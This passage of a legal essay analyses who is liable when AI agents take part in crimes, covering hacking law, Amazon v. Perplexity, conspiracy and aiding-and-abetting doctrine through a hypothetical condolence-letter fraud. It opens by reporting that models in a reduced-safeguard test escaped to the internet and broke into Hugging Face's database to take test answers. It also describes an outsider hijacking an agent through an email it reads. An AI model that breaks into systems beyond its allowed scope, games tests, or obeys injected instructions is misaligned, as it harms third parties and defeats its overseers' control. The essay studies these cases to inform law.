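In July 2026, a real agent followed the pattern of variant B. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the test in an isolated environment, with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models found a way onto the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its production database and took the answers (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

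OpenAI concluded that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The break-in was itself unlawful access, while the steps in the condolence-letter case were lawful, but in both cases the goal was permitted and no human chose the method. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so the difficulty here does not come from having too many parties.

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a note by a law firm, a civil claimant under the provision on obtaining information must show that the defendant:

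1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation or beyond it,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer, which in practice includes almost any computer on the internet,
5. causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The models entered Hugging Face's internet-connected server without its authorisation and took information from it. Investigating would probably cost more than $5,000. It is harder to show that anyone entered "intentionally". According to OpenAI, its staff meant the models to attack a practice target in a closed environment, and no human decided to enter Hugging Face. Section 2(b) does not solve this problem, because it requires somebody to have willfully caused the entry.

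A programmer can come close to this position and still be guilty, as in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself across the early internet and crashed far more machines than he expected. An appeal court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the prosecutor did not have to prove that he intended the damage. If OpenAI's staff had directed the models at Hugging Face and misjudged the consequences, they would be in the same position as Morris.

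Even if a prosecutor showed that running such capable models with fewer safeguards was reckless, that alone would not establish an offence under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act's provision on recklessly causing damage applies only to a person who first intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In England, the basic hacking offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires that the person intended to secure access and knew at the time that it was unauthorised.

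A civil suit is now testing California's equivalent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access, and it relies on AB 316, the California law that rules out blaming the AI as a defense. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even without that defense available to OpenAI, the claimant still appears to need proof that the company acted knowingly.

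Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, while existing law held nobody liable (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more hopeful about civil law, telling a Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could hold companies accountable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

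Ohm agreed that the need to prove intent could limit hacking and other criminal laws, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Weil's warning is therefore strongest for criminal liability. It is much more doubtful as a prediction that victims will have nobody to sue, and senators including Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy are already proposing to widen developers' liability.

### Whether an agent may enter a website with its user's permission

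Most agents that enter other people's computers do so for ordinary reasons, such as buying something from a shop where the user has an account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that did this. The assistant used customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, held that a website can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that party, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. If the third party carries on after a cease-and-desist letter, its access is unauthorised. Amazon had sent Perplexity such letters. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a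 district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that the customers' permission was not enough.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the result on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Cooley reports that the judges first asked who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. They held that access means entering the system itself, and that "whoever" in the statute refers to a person, not a software tool. The customer had therefore accessed the computers, with the assistant's help.

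The route the data took was critical. The assistant took screenshots on the customer's own computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, whereas Power Ventures had used its own systems to send messages on Facebook. In September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

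On this reasoning, an agent does not need to inherit its user's permission, because the user is the one accessing the account. That protects Perplexity but exposes users to liability. Someone who sends a browser agent into a stranger's account has accessed that account and cannot attribute the access to the company that made the tool. If the agent guesses the stranger's password on its own initiative, the user may still have "accessed" the account, but hardly intentionally.

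The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It left open contract and tort claims, and said the answer might differ if an agent had more autonomy or its maker communicated directly with the website. Many agents run on their deployer's own servers, so Perplexity's defence may not protect their deployers. It also would not have helped OpenAI much, since no outside customer had directed the models into Hugging Face.

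The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to further another crime. The order expressly includes using agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later crime. It creates no new offences, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out, so it does not change the intent requirement.

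The condolence-letter case falls outside this instruction, although wire fraud is on the list. The user's agent compiled the names from public notices and did not break into any system. If the agent had taken them from a hospital's patient records, the case would have become a priority.

### An agent steered by an outsider

The outsider's guilt in variant C is no harder to establish in law than the user's in variant A. Section 2(b) covers a person who causes letters to be sent, whether through their own agent or someone else's. Coco gives a similar example in which a specialist corrupts the data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals, while the enemy's forces suspect nothing. Coco would treat the specialist as the direct perpetrator of the attack.

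The account holder committed no crime by owning an agent that read the wrong email. They did not ask for the letters or intend to defraud anyone. Their legal position changes only if they discover what the agent is doing and let it continue.

The evidence implicates the wrong person, because the company, the mailbox and the letters all trace back to the account holder, while the outsider may be known only as a voice on an untraceable telephone. Krook observes that when nobody can identify the user, the authorities have a strong incentive to find a way to blame whoever they can identify. The account holder's best protection is the deployer's log, if it includes the text that the agent read just before it started the scheme. A guilty user could also falsely claim a hijacking, so investigators would need to check where the $1.2 million went and who made the calls.

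### People hired for a fragment of the crime

An agent with a payment card can also hire people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents post jobs for humans, such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting. In his example of a terrorist plot, one person buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, and others rent storage space, find the location of a sporting event and buy tickets to it. Each job is legal, and none of these people knows about the others.

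Each of them is an innocent agent, for the same reason as Saunders's wife. But a hired person who knows the plan and carries out a criminal act can be guilty as a principal, even though nobody can prosecute the agent that hired them. Krook adds that someone who suspects a crime and decides not to ask questions may also have a guilty mind.

In the condolence-letter case, a person the agent hired to empty the mailbox would not be liable unless they learned what the mail was for. A person hired to read the debt script to forty widows would face a greater risk of liability, because they would hear the widows' replies.

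Since the Serious Crime Act 2007 came into force in England, a person who does something capable of helping an offence, intending to help or believing that the offence will happen, can be guilty even if nobody commits it. Krook's statement that helpers generally escape liability if the crime never takes place, unless they encouraged it, is therefore out of date for England.

### Krook's twenty combinations

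Krook tests the law on five scenarios, each with a user, an agent, a developer and a hired person, giving twenty combinations of scenario and party. He finds clear criminal liability in one combination and none in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on proving a mental state. The table leaves out the agent because it is never liable.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|
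| The agent pursues a lawful goal by criminal means | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user sets out to commit a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents instruct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

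The nine failures out of twenty are less alarming than they sound because five of them concern the agent itself, which no court could punish anyway. Only four of the fifteen human combinations end without liability. One of those four is the unidentified user, who escapes because the police cannot find them, as can happen with a masked burglar. The ten uncertain results are also less worrying than they look, since guilt in most serious crimes depends on proving a state of mind. The tally also doesn't show how often each scenario happens.

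The real gap is in the top row, which includes variant B. Krook proposes to fill it partly with strict liability offences for users who run commonly known risks, and a separate offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. The safeguards offence would mostly catch people like the user in variant A, who is already guilty of fraud. Strict liability could reach variant B, because if everyone knows that agents sometimes make things up, a user who read out an unchecked claim about a debt would be guilty, however sincerely they believed it.

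## Conspiracy among the people who use, run or build the agent

Conspiracy looks made for a harm built out of lawful steps, because the crime lies in the agreement, and what people then do to carry it out can be perfectly legal. An American prosecutor typically has to prove three elements:

1. Two or more people agree to commit a crime. They can do so tacitly.
2. The defendant intends to join the agreement and intends that someone commit the crime.
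3. At least one of them does an "overt act", meaning any act that moves the plan forward.

The third element varies. The general federal conspiracy statute requires an overt act, but federal appeal courts do not require one for conspiracy to commit mail or wire fraud, which carries the same maximum sentence as the fraud itself. Washington State requires a "substantial step". In England, the Criminal Law Act 1977 requires nothing beyond the agreement. In *R v Jackson* (1985), which Krook describes, the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, so that he might get a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiring to pervert the course of justice, although the plan depended on a verdict that nobody could predict.

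If two people had planned the condolence-letter fraud together, registering the company would have been enough of an overt act for a conspiracy charge. A lone fraudster who had only registered the company probably could not yet be charged with attempt.

However, none of the three variants contains such a pair. To charge conspiracy, a prosecutor has to find a second party, and the candidates are the agent, the deployer, the developer and other users.

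### Agreeing with a machine

Most cases about who counts as a second party to a conspiracy have involved undercover police. In *State v. Pacheco* (1994), a deputy sheriff offered to kill a drug buyer for $10,000 and went to the buyer's motel with a loaded gun. His supposed partner was an informer working with the FBI. A jury acquitted Pacheco of attempted murder but convicted him of conspiracy to murder. The Washington Supreme Court reversed that conviction because the informer had only pretended to agree. The majority reasoned that the law punishes conspiracy separately because groups are more dangerous than individuals, and that a pretended partner adds no danger.

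Federal courts apply the same two-sided rule. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Conspiracy—Sears Charge*, a model jury instruction, there is no conspiracy if the defendant's only partner was a government agent who secretly meant to frustrate it. By the same reasoning, there is no conspiracy if the only partner was software that cannot agree to anything.

The Model Penal Code takes a one-sided approach, in which only the defendant's agreement matters, whatever the partner was really thinking. Burgman (1979), in *Unilateral Conspiracy*, counted thirty states with such statutes, although courts in several still required a genuine agreement. Washington's legislature overturned the *Pacheco* rule in 1997, according to its *Final Bill Report*. The state's current statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, also rules out the defence that the partner "lacked the capacity to commit an offense".

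Even if that phrase seems to describe an AI agent, the statute still requires the defendant to agree with "one or more persons". The Model Penal Code has the same requirement and defines a person as a human being or, where relevant, a company or association. Under the one-sided rule, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what was in the partner's mind, but there must still be a partner. The case is harder if someone joins a plot online believing that the organiser is human when it is really an AI agent. The Code's reasoning favours conviction, because it aims to punish a person's firm purpose to commit a crime, but its wording favours acquittal.

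Some scholars would rely less on mental states. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating blame and that courts routinely infer or attribute it, so an AI system's lack of a mind need not end the inquiry. Asil and Wollmann (2024) imagine a case in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?* in which a company's pricing AI proposes collusion to a rival's pricing manager, the manager agrees, and the AI raises the price. They argue that this meets the agreement and intent requirements of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and could make both firms and the manager criminally liable.

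The antitrust example is more convincing than the condolence-letter equivalent because it has two companies and a human manager, and the AI sets prices for one company. The agent in the condolence-letter case works for the user. If each of its replies counted as the deployer's consent, the deployer would have joined every crime that anyone planned on its service. Variants A and B would fail even a purely functional test, because the user and the agent never share a criminal plan.

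The lack of a conspiracy charge matters more with AI agents than it did with police informers. The *Pacheco* majority was not worried about losing conspiracy because the same conduct would almost always amount to attempt or solicitation, which is asking someone to commit a crime. But the Code's solicitation offence also requires "another person", so a user who plans with an agent faces only attempt. Unlike a police informer, an agent also makes the crime more likely to succeed, so part of the traditional reason for punishing conspirators early applies. Another part, the difficulty of detecting a group, is weaker when the deployer keeps a log of everything the agent did.

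### When a supplier joins a customer's crime

A deployer, unlike the agent, can conspire. Its existing agreement with the user is only a contract to supply software, so the prosecutor would have to prove a further agreement, probably a tacit one, to help the fraud succeed.

*United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned twenty-two illegal stills around Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged the distillers and several merchants who had dealt in sugar, yeast and cans. Some of the merchants probably knew what the goods were for, and one had refused a customer credit because the man's business was "too risky". The U.S. Supreme Court held that the merchants were not conspirators, because the evidence, including casual meetings and vague indications of larger sales, did not show that they knew the distillers had an agreement with one another.

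*Falcone* left open whether a seller could conspire with the buyer alone, which is the only conspiracy possible when a single user plans the fraud. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a seller could. A mail-order wholesaler had sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but in late 1939 Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. The wholesaler promoted bulk orders with a 50 percent discount, even after the federal narcotics bureau warned it that convicted doctors were using it as a source. Once, when Tate ordered 1,100 tablets on one form, the wholesaler sent 1,000 and advised him to reorder the other 100 on a separate form.

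Nobody from the company ever met Tate, but the Court inferred a tacit agreement from their long course of dealing. The overt acts were sales that would have been lawful but for their volume, frequency and repetition and the company's intent to further Tate's trade. The inference was easier because the law restricted the sale of morphine and such quantities had no innocent explanation. An agent that builds websites and writes letters is much more like sugar than morphine. In a footnote, the Court also allowed sellers "fairly broad latitude" to keep supplying a customer they know to be a criminal, as long as they do not stimulate the purchases.

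The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria* (1967) applied these decisions to a service. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering business and admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes, including one who paid for 500 calls a month. He told the police, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." The court held that this proved knowledge but not an intent to further prostitution. Without direct evidence, a court could infer that intent from facts that give the supplier a stake in the crime, such as inflated prices, goods with no lawful use, a volume of business grossly out of proportion to legitimate demand, or a large share of business from criminals.

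A stake may be unnecessary when the crime is very serious. The court thought that an operator who knew his service was helping someone to extort a ransom or distribute heroin, and continued to provide it, might be guilty on the basis of that knowledge alone. The crime in this case, prostitution, was only a misdemeanour, and the court declined to decide whether knowledge would be enough for every felony.

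Suppose the deployer in the condolence-letter case charges every customer either $40 a month or $2 a request, so sixty requests cost $120 at the per-request rate.

| Sign | Flat subscription | Fee per task |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated price | Absent, since all customers pay $40 | Absent, since all customers pay $2 |
| Unusual volume | Weak, since extra use earns the deployer nothing | Stronger in principle, since extra use earns money, but sixty requests a month is ordinary |
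| No lawful use | Absent, since honest firms order the same work | Absent, for the same reason |
| Very serious offence | Arguable, if someone at the deployer knows of the fraud | The same |

The per-task fee gives the deployer slightly more interest in the fraud, but $120 from a scheme that takes $1.2 million is hardly a stake in it. A prosecution of FedEx suggests that such fees prove little. According to Just Security, the Department of Justice charged the company in 2014 with conspiring to distribute controlled drugs, alleging that it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials. FedEx treated those pharmacies like its other customers. The department dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why, so the case set no precedent. However, the judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended the drugs to be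 distributed illegally.

Other ways of charging would look worse for the deployer. A deployer that took 5 percent of what its customers raised would make $60,000 from the forty victims. A surcharge for work that other services refuse would resemble the example in *Lauria* of a landlord who charges a prostitute inflated rent. If most of a deployer's subscribers were fraudsters, even a flat fee would give it a stake in the fraud. These arrangements would matter only if someone at the company also knew about the crime.

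The last row of the table is the most dangerous for the deployer. Defrauding widows of $30,000 each is a felony and, unlike untaxed distilling, plainly wrong in itself, so a Californian prosecutor could argue that knowledge alone supports an inference of intent. The prosecutor would have to show that an employee actually knew about the fraud, and an unread alert on day 18 does not show that. If an employee had confirmed the fraud that day and left the account open, the latitude in *Direct Sales* would still help the company in a federal court. The company would lose that help if its staff then offered the user a bulk discount, or explained how to divide a flagged request so that the monitor would miss it. Such an explanation would closely resemble the wholesaler's advice to use a separate form.

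Direct involvement of this kind removes the need to look for signs of a stake. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Roy*, a companion case to *Lauria*, the operator of another answering service had put two supposed prostitutes in touch with each other, and they had agreed to share profits.

Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, applies *Lauria* to the shooting at Florida State University, where a man killed two people after asking ChatGPT about ammunition and the busiest time at the student union. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation. Sheppard argues that OpenAI's developers would have Lauria's defence, because they had no stake in the crime and did not want it to happen. This is persuasive if no human at the company knew of the plan in time. But it gives too little weight to the court's comments in *Lauria* about very serious crimes.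 If an employee had read the conversation, understood it and let it continue, the lack of a stake might not have mattered.

A developer that supplies the model to a separate deployer is even further from conspiracy liability than the deployer. Its position is much like that of the two Falcones, who sold sugar to wholesale grocers that resold some of it to distillers. To be liable, the developer would have to know about the fraud and intend to advance it, and it receives only the deployer's ordinary payment for model traffic. Aiding and abetting, which requires no agreement, raises separate questions for both companies.

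### Answering for a partner's crimes

Joining a conspiracy can make a person guilty of crimes that somebody else commits. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), two brothers, Walter and Daniel, had agreed to deal in whiskey in breach of the tax laws. Walter alone carried out the offences, some while Daniel was in prison for other crimes, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Daniel's convictions for six of them.

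The rule applies only if the partner commits the crime to further the conspiracy, the crime falls within the scope of the plan, and it is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the agreement. A conspirator can also withdraw, but must do something to disavow or defeat the plan rather than just lose interest in it.

Suppose the user in variant A recruits a friend on day 18, who agrees to the fraud but only pays for the mailbox. The friend would be liable for the fraudulent calls and mailings from then on, which bring in $900,000, but not for the earlier ones. If the user also opened credit accounts in the widows' names, a jury would have to decide whether the friend could have foreseen it. But if the agent opened the accounts on its own initiative, *Pinkerton* would not apply, because the agent is not a co-conspirator and no human partner has committed that crime. Delegating to software can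 therefore leave a conspirator with less liability than delegating to a person.

The rule greatly increases a deployer's criminal liability for crossing the line in *Direct Sales*, since a company that joined the plan would also be guilty of the foreseeable frauds that followed. Justice Rutledge, dissenting in *Pinkerton*, objected that guilt for serious crimes should be personal and that the Court was borrowing from the law of business partnerships. Clement, Murphy and Pallaki (2025) also challenged the rule in a petition for Deon Reese, arguing that the Court had invented a form of liability that only Congress could create. On 12 January, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) declined to hear the case, which leaves the rule in force without endorsing it. English law has no equivalent. A conspirator there is guilty of a partner's completed crime only by assisting or encouraging it.

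### Several users, each with one fragment

Three people could divide the condolence-letter scheme among three accounts. One has an agent register the company and build the website, another has an agent compile the list and send the letters, and the third makes the calls. Each account's log looks even more innocent than the original sixty requests, but if the three have agreed on the fraud, they are all conspirators.

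Conspirators do not all have to know one another. According to Saylor Academy's criminal law textbook, a conspirator need only be aware that other members exist. The person who builds the website could therefore deal only with the caller and still be in a conspiracy with the person who sends the letters, as long as the builder knows that the caller has recruited somebody else for the same fraud. A builder who thinks the business is honest is not a conspirator, even if the website helps the fraud.

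Two Supreme Court decisions show what makes a plan shared. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), many borrowers got fraudulent loans through the same broker, Simon Brown. The Court held that this was not one conspiracy, because the borrowers had nothing to do with one another's loans. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), salesmen each sold part of a large consignment of whiskey above the legal price. They did not all know one another, but each knew that the consignment was too big for one salesman and that others must be selling the rest. The Court upheld their convictions for a single conspiracy. In the condolence-letter scheme, a caller who receives a finished list and hears that the letters have already gone out is in the salesmen's position if the caller also knows the debts are invented.

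Treating users of the same AI service as partners because their requests fit together is a common error. Suppose a service has 100,000 customers, and in one month 2,000 of them register a company, 1,000 compile a mailing list and 500 write condolence letters. An investigator who picks one customer from each group can form a billion different trios, almost all made up of strangers with honest purposes. In *Direct Sales*, the Court warned against building conspiracy charges by "piling inference upon inference".

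Similar wording is also weaker evidence of an agreement when people use agents to write. The same unusual sentence in two letters would once have suggested copying or a shared draft, but the same model may now have written both for people who have never heard of each other. A file that passes from one account to another is also weaker evidence if the users' agents can exchange work automatically.

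Better evidence comes from what the people did themselves, such as writing to each other about the debts, paying for one another's accounts or dividing the victims' money. If the $30,000 payments reached one bank account and a third of each went on to the person who built the website, a jury would have good reason to infer an agreement. It would still need some evidence that the builder knew the money came from a lie.

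## Aiding and abetting by the deployer or developer

A deployer can be liable for a customer's crime without agreeing to commit it. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), a person who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. Civil aiding-and-abetting liability lets victims recover money from someone who helped the wrongdoer. The forty victims in the condolence-letter case would probably care more about civil liability, since the user may have spent the $1.2 million by the time anyone sues.

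### *Rosemond* and the timing of knowledge

Kagan (2014), writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Justus C. Rosemond, Petitioner v. United States*, explained that a prosecutor must prove that the helper took an affirmative act to further the offence and intended to facilitate it. Justus Rosemond had gone to a park with two companions to sell a pound of marijuana. The buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired several shots. Witnesses disagreed about who had fired, so prosecutors argued that Rosemond had abetted the use of a gun in a drug crime even if a companion was the shooter.

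The act of aiding is easy to prove because help with any part of a crime counts, however small. Rosemond's role in the drug sale was therefore enough, even if he did nothing to help with the gun. By that standard, renting the mailbox would be enough in the condolence-letter case.

Intent is harder to prove because it must extend to the whole crime. Under Judge Learned Hand's usual formula, the helper must take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Kagan made this less demanding by treating anyone who actively participates in a scheme, knowing its extent and character, as intending it, even if they would have preferred a different plan. But they must have that knowledge early enough to act on it, for example by walking away. The Court set aside the judgment against Rosemond because the trial judge had not told the jury that Rosemond needed to know about the gun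 in advance.

This timing rule protects the deployer for the first 17 days. The company did not know about the fraud when its agent helped with it in that period, and learning about it later cannot make that help criminal. The rule does not protect the company for work the agent does after someone there learns of the fraud.

It is less clear that a business serving the general public "actively participates" in a customer's crime. In a footnote, the Court took no position on people who only incidentally facilitate a crime, such as a shop owner who sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use it. A deployer is much more like the shop owner than like Rosemond.

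### The burglar's bookkeeper

The civil rule comes largely from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision of the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. Bernard Welch, a prolific burglar, shot and killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who had surprised him during a break-in. Halberstam's widow sued Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years. Hamilton had never gone on a burglary, but she typed letters to the buyers of stolen goods, kept the accounts and received the payments. The court held her liable for the killing, using a test with three elements:

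1. The person whom the defendant helps commits a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. When helping, the defendant is generally aware of having a role in some illegal or tortious activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assists the wrongful act.

The court considered six factors to decide whether help was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

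Hamilton's work was clerical, like most of the agent's, and the court accepted that her acts were neutral on their own. It held her liable because of what she must have understood about Welch, who went out in the evenings and melted down gold and silver in the garage. She did not have to know about the killing, or even that the crimes were burglaries. Nobody at the deployer sees as much of the user's life as Hamilton saw of Welch's. Victims bringing a civil claim must also prove that the help was substantial, whereas a prosecutor can rely on any help.

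### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American antiterrorism law that covers aiding and abetting. They alleged that ISIS used the platforms and that the companies did little to prevent it, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* summarises the claim. Congress had named *Halberstam* as the framework for such cases. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, in an opinion by Justice Thomas that proceeds roughly as follows:

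1. **Purpose of the test.** The Court thought that applying *Halberstam*'s elements and factors rigidly might not work for internet platforms, according to Faegre Drinker (2023), a law firm. It took their common thread to be "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".
2. **Balance.** Courts weigh knowledge and help together. If the help is slight, the victim needs stronger evidence that the defendant meant to assist. If it is direct and extraordinary, a court can infer conscious participation more readily.
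3. **Connection.** The defendant must have assisted the wrong for which the victim is suing, which here was the nightclub attack. A remote connection calls for more deliberate help, or as Courthouse News quotes Thomas, "the more attenuated the nexus, the more courts should demand".
4. **Conduct.** The companies opened their platforms to almost everyone, and their algorithms matched any content to users likely to want it. ISIS received no special treatment. Failing to remove it was inaction, and the relatives identified no duty to act.
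5. **Result.** The companies knew in general that ISIS was using their services, but they had little connection with the attack and no apparent wish to help it.

In the condolence-letter scheme, for example, a shopkeeper who sells the user stamps gives only slight help, so the victims would need something like a confession that the shopkeeper wanted the fraud to succeed. A freelance writer who invents debts and drafts a telephone script about them helps the fraud itself so much that a jury would need hardly any other evidence. The agent's help in variant A falls in between, because the agent found the victims and wrote the letters that made the calls believable, but the user supplied the lie.

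The Court also left room for liability if someone provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. It cited the morphine wholesaler in *Direct Sales* as an example.

### Knowing about wrongdoing and continuing to serve

In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same principles to gun makers. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they had aided illegal sales that armed drug cartels. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, had little doubt that some such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but this was not enough to make them liable. Mexico did not identify the dealers who broke the law (Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, 2025), and the manufacturers sold through independent distributors. Kagan wrote that a manufacturer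 does not become an accomplice just by failing to make independent shops obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

A developer that supplies its model to other companies could rely heavily on this decision. It surely knows that some deployers have fraudulent customers, but not who those customers are. A victim who cannot connect the developer to a particular fraud would have to show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance" to fraud generally. The defence is weaker for the deployer, because it has the customer's account name and a log.

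Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had more specific information than the gun makers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but according to the record companies it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. In March, the Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026).

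The majority held that a provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. An agent that writes a different letter for every recipient tailors its work in the everyday sense, but its service would not count as tailored under the Court's test because honest businesses use it too.

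In *Cox*, a copyright case, the majority relied on copyright precedents and on a reluctance to expand liability that the Copyright Act does not mention. The decision does not settle who is liable for fraud, but a deployer's lawyer will still cite it to argue that knowing about misuse and failing to stop it does not prove intent.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was far too narrow. She pointed out that it would let a provider sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who said that a more scrupulous competitor had cut him off for piracy. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, in which a person who acts while substantially certain of the consequences counts as intending them. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable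 even if they didn't want anyone shot.

Cox was not liable under her approach because it knew only which connection had been used, not whether the infringer was the subscriber, a relative or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A deployer would usually find this argument harder to make because its log ties each request to one account and records what the agent did in response. In variant C, however, the account holder is not the person behind the scheme.

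State courts, where the victims would probably sue, may be less forgiving than the *Cox* majority. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), the California Court of Appeal said that a bank's ordinary transactions for a customer can amount to substantial assistance if the bank actually knows the transactions are helping the customer commit a specific tort. Suspicious activity alone does not prove that knowledge.

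### What separated Backpage from FedEx

The American prosecution of Backpage's executives shows how a company's conduct can prove intent. Backpage was a classified advertising website that the Justice Department called the leading internet forum for prostitution adverts. Its chief executive and sales director pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a jury convicted two other executives of conspiring to promote prostitution. The jury convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey of only one count, concealing money abroad, and could not agree on most of the charges against him. Proving each individual's guilt was difficult even with unusually strong evidence about the company.

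The case against FedEx, by contrast, collapsed during the trial. Two drug enforcement agents who were in regular contact with the company had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. Its competitor UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million, so the outcome at trial does not mean there was no risk.

Just Security draws three tests from the contrast. The last column applies them to the deployer in the condolence-letter case.

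| Test | Backpage | FedEx | The deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific was the help? | Staff edited adverts and coached customers on getting past moderation | It carried parcels | Very specific, but software did the work |
| Did it mainly serve criminals? | The coaching was useful only to people selling illegal services | It gave all customers the same service | It gives all customers the same service |
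| Did the company shape its business around them? | It pursued the market after Craigslist closed its adult section | Illegal pharmacies were a small part of its business | No sign of it |

The deployer resembles Backpage on the first test and FedEx on the other two. But specific help matters mainly as evidence of what the helper knew. A Backpage employee who deleted the price of sex from an advert had read the advert. When an agent edits a letter, possibly no human at the deployer has read it, so equally specific help is much weaker evidence that the deployer knew what the letter said. It would be different if staff had told the agent to reword requests that the company's own filter had blocked.

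The Justice Department's stated policy also favours companies that sell general-purpose tools. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" and that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible when other people misuse them. Galeotti was speaking about digital assets but called the law "technology neutral". The speech is only a statement of how one administration will use its discretion, and it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent victims from suing.

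Earlier that month, a Manhattan jury had convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm is a developer of Tornado Cash, software that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the trial judge for an acquittal, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought to retry him on the two undecided charges.

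Storm's conviction is a poor precedent for prosecuting a deployer because it depends on a statute against transmitting money the defendant knows is connected with crime, and no similar federal statute covers running an AI agent. But a deployer would struggle to use Storm's main defence, that he could not control the software once it was on the blockchain, because the deployer runs every task itself and can close an account in seconds.

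### Whether an agent's help is different from a platform's

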